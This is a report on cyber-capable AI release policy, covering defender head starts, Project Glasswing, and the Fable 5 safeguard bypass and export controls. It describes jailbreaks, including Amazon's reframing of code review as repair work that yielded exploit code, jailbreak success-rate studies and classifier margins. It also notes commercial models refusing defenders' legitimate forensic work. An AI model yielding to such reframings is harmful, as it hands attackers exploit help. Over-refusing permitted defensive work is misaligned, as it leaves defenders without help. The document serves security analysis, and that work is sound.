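The finding that a useful window exists is more reliable than the estimate of its length. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, and Mythos Preview has found thousands. There is also no public data on what a week of delay costs a developer. The researchers chose a cost of 0.05 from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, so their choice partly determines the answer.

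The success rates are the main weakness because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five invented experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results and the developers' own reports. When the researchers varied the rates at random to reflect the experts' disagreements, a defender-first window was still best in 80–95% of cases. But because one model played all five experts, they probably share its mistakes, and this check cannot detect an error they all make.

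One experiment suggests that the panel underestimated the difference between the two models. Anthropic asked both to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to results quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The panel's rates for building an exploit, 0.14 and 0.26, differ by less than a factor of two. The experiment covered one part of one browser and counted attempts rather than weeks, so its numbers can't directly replace the panel's. Still, a larger difference would strengthen the case for a head start, because holding attackers to the older model would slow them more.

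### What if attackers have another source?

In this game the attacker cannot get a model as good as the defender's until the window closes. Real attackers may steal the weights, copy the model through distillation, buy access from a reseller or use a rival's release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from these substitutes. Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get its abilities. A well-funded state may find a substitute sooner than a hospital or a volunteer programmer, and the restriction then mostly holds back defenders.

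Commey uses two rates to calculate the chance that a head start works. Attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ per year, so they wait 1/λ years on average. If they have several independent routes to a substitute, λ is the sum of the rates for each route. Selected defenders put protection in place at rate μ, and the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years. The head start works if the defenders finish before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release.

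The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

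Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year, an average wait of nearly 13 months. If μ is 2, defenders need six months on average. With a window of 24 weeks, or 0.46 years, the first factor is then 2/2.95 = 0.68, the second is 0.74, and the chance of success is about 50%. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, it is 58%. The table shows how the chance changes with each side's speed for the same 24-week window.

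| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Defenders need 6 months on average | Defenders need 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute ever | 60% | 84% |
| 12.6 months | 50% | 73% |
| 7 months | 44% | 65% |
| 4 months | 36% | 55% |
| 1 month | 14% | 25% |

Slow defenders do more harm here than quick substitutes, unless the substitutes arrive almost at once. Starting from the 50% case, eliminating every substitute would raise the chance to 60%, while doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to 73%. A longer window has limited benefit, since the chance would be only 68% even if the developer never released the model publicly.

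The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how quickly one kind of substitute, the open-weight model, arrives. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper to run, with a long simulated attack costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

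Commey warns against treating such a gap as the attackers' waiting time, because some attackers may steal a model sooner and others may lack the hardware to run an open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, came with a recommendation to use at least 64 specialised processors. Still, for a gap of four to seven months, the table gives the 24-week window a 36% to 65% chance of success.

### The case for releasing the weights

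Substitutes can even justify publishing a dual-use model's weights. If sophisticated attackers will soon have similar abilities anyway, keeping the model closed costs defenders a tool and protects them from little. In a simplified version of the analysis, Commey derives the attackers' substitution rate above which open release does more good than controlled access:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

Here ρ is the discount rate, which gives less weight to harm further in the future. θ is how much worse open release would be than controlled access if attackers had no substitute, divided by the total harm sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a θ of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.35 a year, so open release is better if attackers would otherwise wait less than about 2.9 years for a substitute. At θ = 0.9, open release is better only if they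 would wait less than four months.

The threshold θ does not always lie between 0 and 1. If θ is 1 or more, controlled access is always better, however quickly attackers find substitutes. This can happen when many unskilled people would misuse a free model, or when permanently losing control of it would be very harmful. If θ is zero or less, the benefits of openness outweigh its risks even when attackers have no substitutes.

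A fuller version compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards. Skilled attackers can remove safeguards from an open model, but others may not bother, so removable safeguards still have some value. At the baseline settings, the defender-first window does slightly better than open weights with safeguards. The best window is 1.72 years, but little can be concluded from that length because it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed.

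The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of settings, open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the settings, so these percentages are not probabilities. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%. Controlled access also did much better when there was more casual misuse, ranking first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

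The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Landolt and colleagues show how much a head start helps defenders if attackers stay behind, while Commey shows how quickly that benefit disappears if attackers catch up. Setting a release date from either study would require real figures for how fast defenders repair software.

### What Project Glasswing found and what it fixed

Some of those figures come from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

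The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Some of the findings are easy to check. For example, Willison traced one repair, in the operating system OpenBSD, to code that was 27 years old.

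Anthropic did not publish a total for the partners' repairs, but it keeps a public count for the open-source projects it scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
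| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. The two dates are 23 weeks apart, almost exactly the length of the window that Landolt and colleagues calculated. In that time maintainers patched about 530 flaws and received about 3,500 new reports. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates before publishing the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

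These figures allow a rough estimate of μ. On average, about 3,000 reported flaws were open during those 0.45 years, and maintainers closed 530 of them, a rate of about 0.4 per flaw per year. With μ at 0.4 instead of 2, Commey's formula gives a 14% chance that protection for a given flaw arrives in time, down from 50%. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the counts include minor flaws that nobody is in a hurry to fix and leave out some unannounced patches. On the other hand, it leaves out the time Anthropic needs to check a flaw before reporting it and users need to install the patch.

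How quickly flaws are fixed depends on people rather than the AI. Outside security firms check many of the findings, and volunteers maintain much of the software. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. A head start therefore seems much more useful to a company with its own security team than to a small open-source project.

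Garrity (2026) questions Anthropic's numbers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which compares the company's dashboard with its detailed public record. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the record listed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Someone had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. The 18 early fixes also suggest that others were finding the same flaws, and such rediscovery undermines a private head start.

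Schneier's more basic objection, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it gave defenders little advantage, because attackers could use another model. Anthropic concedes in its progress report that public models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The Firefox experiment is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead at building exploits, which an attacker needs to do as well as find flaws.

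### Who was left out?

The first group included few organisations in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join, and that these industries would be better represented. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Even at 200,000, the roughly 200 members at that point would be 0.1% of the total.

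Glasswing's benefits extend beyond its members, because a repair to Linux or Firefox also protects users outside the programme. But those repairs don't fix software that a hospital or town council had built for itself, and their staff could not use Mythos Preview to check it. Some of the people without access accepted the restriction. Willison, an independent programmer, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

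In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters can now apply for the lowest level, according to Anthropic's guidance for customers. The change came six months after the launch partners got the model, and about two weeks after a 24-week window would have closed.

Commey recommends tying a head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. By that standard, Glasswing's head start should have been brief for large companies and much longer for open-source projects, with more help for their maintainers in the meantime. However, a developer can extend the head start it gives defenders but can't stop a competitor from ending it.

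### Did rivals catch up?

When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI already had such a model. On 30 April, 23 days after Glasswing began, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that anyone could use it.

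GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview in tests by AISI, which has models attempt long attacks on simulated company networks without help. On the first network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Mythos Preview completed the second network, in 3 of 10 attempts. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out, the network that GPT-5.5 completed had no active defences, so success there doesn't mean that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

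GPT-5.5 was less convenient for attackers than a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have been, because OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 itself and can monitor users or close their accounts. An open-weight model has no such controls. AISI has warned that open models could soon reach the level of Mythos Preview, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

Kimi K3 partly reached that point. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, 16 weeks after Glasswing began. In a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, it completed the first simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts, TechInformed reported. It was still far behind the leading US models at building exploits, but The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

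Anthropic therefore overestimated how long its closest competitor would take. Its claim about "many" companies is harder to judge, since the first six months ended only on 2 December. The closest competitor matters most when planning a release, because a single comparable public model gives attackers an alternative. A developer that expects a year of exclusivity should plan for much less.

### Dividing the model instead of the calendar

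Besides giving defenders earlier access, developers can also vary what a model will do for different users. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available but restricts access to special versions for security work, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and its successor GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic now does something similar with its latest model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version, while the public gets Fable.

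This arrangement gives ordinary users the benefits of a new model without a long wait, and vetted defenders keep an advantage for as long as the safeguards hold. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards out of their game, so their results don't measure how much of that advantage the safeguards preserve. With weak safeguards, restricted access would be close to a public release.

Safeguards can also block defenders. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that they first tried commercial models, which refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. Vetted access is meant for such cases, but a company has to arrange it before an emergency. Commey suggests that operators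 of important systems also keep an open model ready.

Vetting users doesn't help a developer that publishes weights, but the developer could try to weaken the model's dangerous skills, for instance by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Anyone who wanted the missing knowledge would then have to teach it to the model, which probably takes more work than retraining the model to stop refusing.

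But filtering the data may remove less of the skill than the developer hopes. According to The Decoder, AISI sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the model much worse for everyone else, so a model trained on little material about cyberattacks might still be good at them.

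## What happened when a bypass of Claude Fable 5 came to light?

Releasing separate versions of a model to vetted defenders and to the public works only while the public version's safeguards hold. Anthropic tried this arrangement in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone. The bypass appears to have been minor, since much weaker models could produce the same results, but most of the evidence for that comes from Anthropic.

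### One model in two versions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, while anyone could use Fable 5. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that wide access would help defenders, because a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle". He also thought Anthropic wanted to be first to market.

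Fable 5 had several layers of protection. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and kept customers' data for 30 days to study attacks. It also used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged something, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. A false alarm therefore usually meant a lower-quality answer rather than no answer.

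According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. At launch, Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. It also warned that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. It expected people to find narrow ones, and hoped to make universal ones so slow and expensive that the company would catch the attacker first.

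### A margin for error

In early July Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, hired break-in tests, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
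| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic accepts the errors in the third row on purpose. A classifier can't detect a user's intentions, and a request to find flaws in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to also block requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

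As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin blocks 80 of them, along with 5,000 harmless requests. With a wider margin, it blocks 95 harmful requests and 40,000 harmless ones, or about 2,300 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That tradeoff may be good if one successful attack could shut down a hospital, and very bad if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

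The margin also reduces the risk from some successful jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, which the classifier should have blocked but which was unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks many. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

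A developer can also use a wide safety margin to avoid delaying a release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company started with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then narrowed the classifier after release. Biologists bore much of the burden of the earlier release, because they got the weaker model for harmless work.

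### The first claims of a jailbreak

Soon after the launch, a well-known red-teamer who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. The published screenshots appeared to show the model giving information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that Pliny had bypassed the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

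0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, ran its whole catalogue of known techniques against Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of the techniques worked on the first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 resisted old attacks much better than its predecessors, but Hall doesn't rate the severity of what the 11 jailbreaks produced, so it is unclear whether all of them were minor in Anthropic's sense.

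Hall blames Pliny's viral post for the government's intervention, but reporters who spoke to officials traced it to Amazon.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon researchers found a bypass while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern, including other developers' models.

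In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours...*, Cai and Haslett (2026) report hearing instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials with concerns that evening or the next morning.

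On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. The officials had already consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and believed they had "proof". Someone close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had been trying to persuade Anthropic for hours.

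The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The defenders Anthropic had vetted therefore lost access to Mythos 5 as well.

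The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to some US organisations, citing "significant progress" in the talks, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

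### What had Amazon found?

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who had received the Amazon paper privately from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work, not a bypass.

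A script that tests a patch usually has to try to trigger the flaw, much as an exploit does, which may explain why the two sides described the same output so differently. Anthropic's description also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk in a list it published a few days later, so the bypass produced a kind of output that the company meant to block, even if this exploit was easy to write.

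Anthropic's main defence is that other models can do the same work. When it gave them the same tasks, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If this is right, an attacker gained nothing from the bypass in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but its comparison covers only the flaws in that report. On harder code, the same technique might let Fable 5 find flaws that the other models miss. To find out, someone would have to test the technique on harder code with each model and compare the results.

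Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories know this kind of work well, but Moussouris says they had not read the Amazon paper, so their letter doesn't independently confirm the paper's contents.

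### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The finding is notable because the department had imposed the controls, though Anthropic, which reported it, also benefits from it.

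The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique, so it is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the bypass Amazon reported but only weak evidence about whether a new one would work.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can weigh the benefit against the disruption. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hinder defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it has. A hospital programmer who needs help with a bug may now get the weaker model, and most such organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris also argues that attackers lose little, because they can use open-weight and foreign models.

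Her argument is strongest for the kind of work in Amazon's report, which other models will do anyway. It is weaker for difficult flaws that only the best models can find, because blocking those requests does deprive an attacker of help.

### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the bypass's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rank ordinary software flaws.

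An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work with severe consequences, and a lower one if an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
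- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets 0.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. People can then raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its breadth.

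Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging program. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If somebody jailbroke a model today and got it to find the same flaw, the gain would be zero, because attackers can already find it with any scanner.

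By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 if weaker models can do everything it unlocked. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position in the June argument. That is defensible, since an attacker with an equally good free tool doesn't need a jailbreak, but it means the score depends on which models are used for comparison. A careless competitor that releases a strong model with poor safeguards would lower the scores of jailbreaks of everyone else's models, and a developer's own earlier models would have the same effect.

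It also matters who scores the severity of a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set the timetable for repairs alone and don't promise to act. Gleave has better access than most because he leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release. A common scale would let both sides describe severity in the same terms, but a developer could still underrate jailbreaks of its own models unless someone independent checks the scores.

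### Was the release premature?

Officials have published little to support any of the reasons behind the government's case. They thought the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they hadn't passed the level of Mythos, although the UK AI Security Institute had judged GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

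Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, though David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order. Even so, the bypass may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

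Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, criticised the lack of a transparent process with consistent rules. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't written the export laws with publicly available AI services in mind. Both objections concern how the government acted, not whether Fable 5 was safe.

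A release is premature only if the model has a serious weakness that the developer knew about and could have defended against. Anthropic could have defended against this bypass, since it built a defence in about two weeks. But there is no sign that it knew of the technique before launch, and the public evidence suggests that the weakness wasn't serious, so on this evidence the release was not premature. That judgement would be weaker if someone showed that the bypass worked on difficult targets or proved that a hostile group had used it.

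The government has a better argument about what Anthropic did next. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. A pause of a few days would have disrupted users much less than the 18-day shutdown did. Anthropic feared the precedent and argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. If its account of the 90-minute deadline is accurate, it also had very little time to decide.

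Anthropic and the government could have had this argument before 9 June. A source close to Anthropic says the company told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic now promises to give government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

### Later tests of Fable 5 and its successor

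In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1. An attacking model pursued 7,826 harmful requests in two ways. In one, it kept rewriting its prompts after seeing the target's replies. In the other, it made a single attempt to persuade the target with a plausible reason. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

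| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, repeated rewriting | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, single persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, cybersecurity requests | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

In cybersecurity, the subject of the June dispute, requests to develop exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. This fits Anthropic's claim that its cyber safeguards are strong, although Franco didn't test Amazon's technique. The results also show a limit of the fallback arrangement, which keeps attackers from using Fable 5's greater skill but passes their requests to a model that is easier to persuade to help.

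Much of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 when attackers repeatedly rewrote their requests came from not answering. Among attempts that got a reply, attackers succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Not answering is a good defence against harmful requests, but Franco's test included no harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how often Fable 5 also failed to answer honest users.

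Fable 5.1 replied more often and was easier to persuade. Its overall result was the worst of the three, and it was especially weak on white-collar crime and psychological manipulation. Part of the decline may come from the test, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and has not rerun the older models with it. A stronger attacker can't easily explain all the results, though, because attacks that repeatedly rewrote child-safety requests succeeded only about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

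## Do attacks and security failures erode public trust?

"Public trust" can mean what people say about AI, whether they keep using a product, or whether governments and employers allow it. A security failure can change one of these without changing the others. The Fable 5 shutdown ended everyone's access to a product in one evening, whatever its users thought of it. People trust a system less after seeing it fail, but much of that trust tends to come back, and many people whose AI agent is attacked never notice. Americans' opinion of AI has worsened even as their use of it has kept growing. The worsening is apparently due more to jobs, energy and the speed of change than to attacks.

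### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments deal with ordinary mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model also made predictions about the same students. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

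The model predicted more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had just watched the model outperform a human, though in one of the four studies that made this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

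People also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen that forecaster's results.

| Study | Model, results unseen | Model, results seen | Human, results unseen | Human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own predictions (361 people) | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, own predictions (410) | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
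| Airlines, repeated (1,036) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, a stranger's predictions (354) | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

The largest fall in confidence in the model, 0.55 points in the first study, is about 0.7 standard deviations, a big effect for an experiment of this kind. Confidence in humans mostly fell less. But in the last study, where the human was a stranger rather than the participant, it fell by 0.32 points, close to the 0.44 for the model. People may therefore seem harsher on machines partly because they are reluctant to doubt themselves. Even in that study, seeing the stranger's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the stranger.

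Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. This is compatible with the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, where participants who had seen no results also had more confidence in the model than in the human, but lost it when they saw the model make errors. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers.

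Unlike users of a forecasting model, chatbot users see the system succeed at many other things. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how their trust had changed after a language model gave them false information. Of the participants, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who had lost trust said they still used ChatGPT, but more carefully. These are self-reports, which are less reliable than measurements of trust before and after. A few participants apparently learned only from the survey that such errors happen.

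### When the failure is an attack

People might react more strongly to an attack than to an accidental failure, because an attacker means harm. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, compared the two in a driving simulator with 38 people, one of whom dropped out. The car drove itself along a motorway while participants worked on a word puzzle. In one run, the turn signals silently failed as the car overtook another. In another run, a message on the car's screen addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin for the return of personal data. The message did not affect how the car drove.

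Average trust scores on the questionnaires did not differ significantly between the two failures and a run in which nothing went wrong, but people behaved differently. Nobody took the wheel in the normal run, while six people did after the silent fault and nine did after the ransom demand. The difference between six and nine could easily be chance. Fewer people went back to their puzzle after the ransom demand (24) than after the silent fault (32), and that difference was statistically significant. One participant took over after seeing the demand and crashed about four seconds later.

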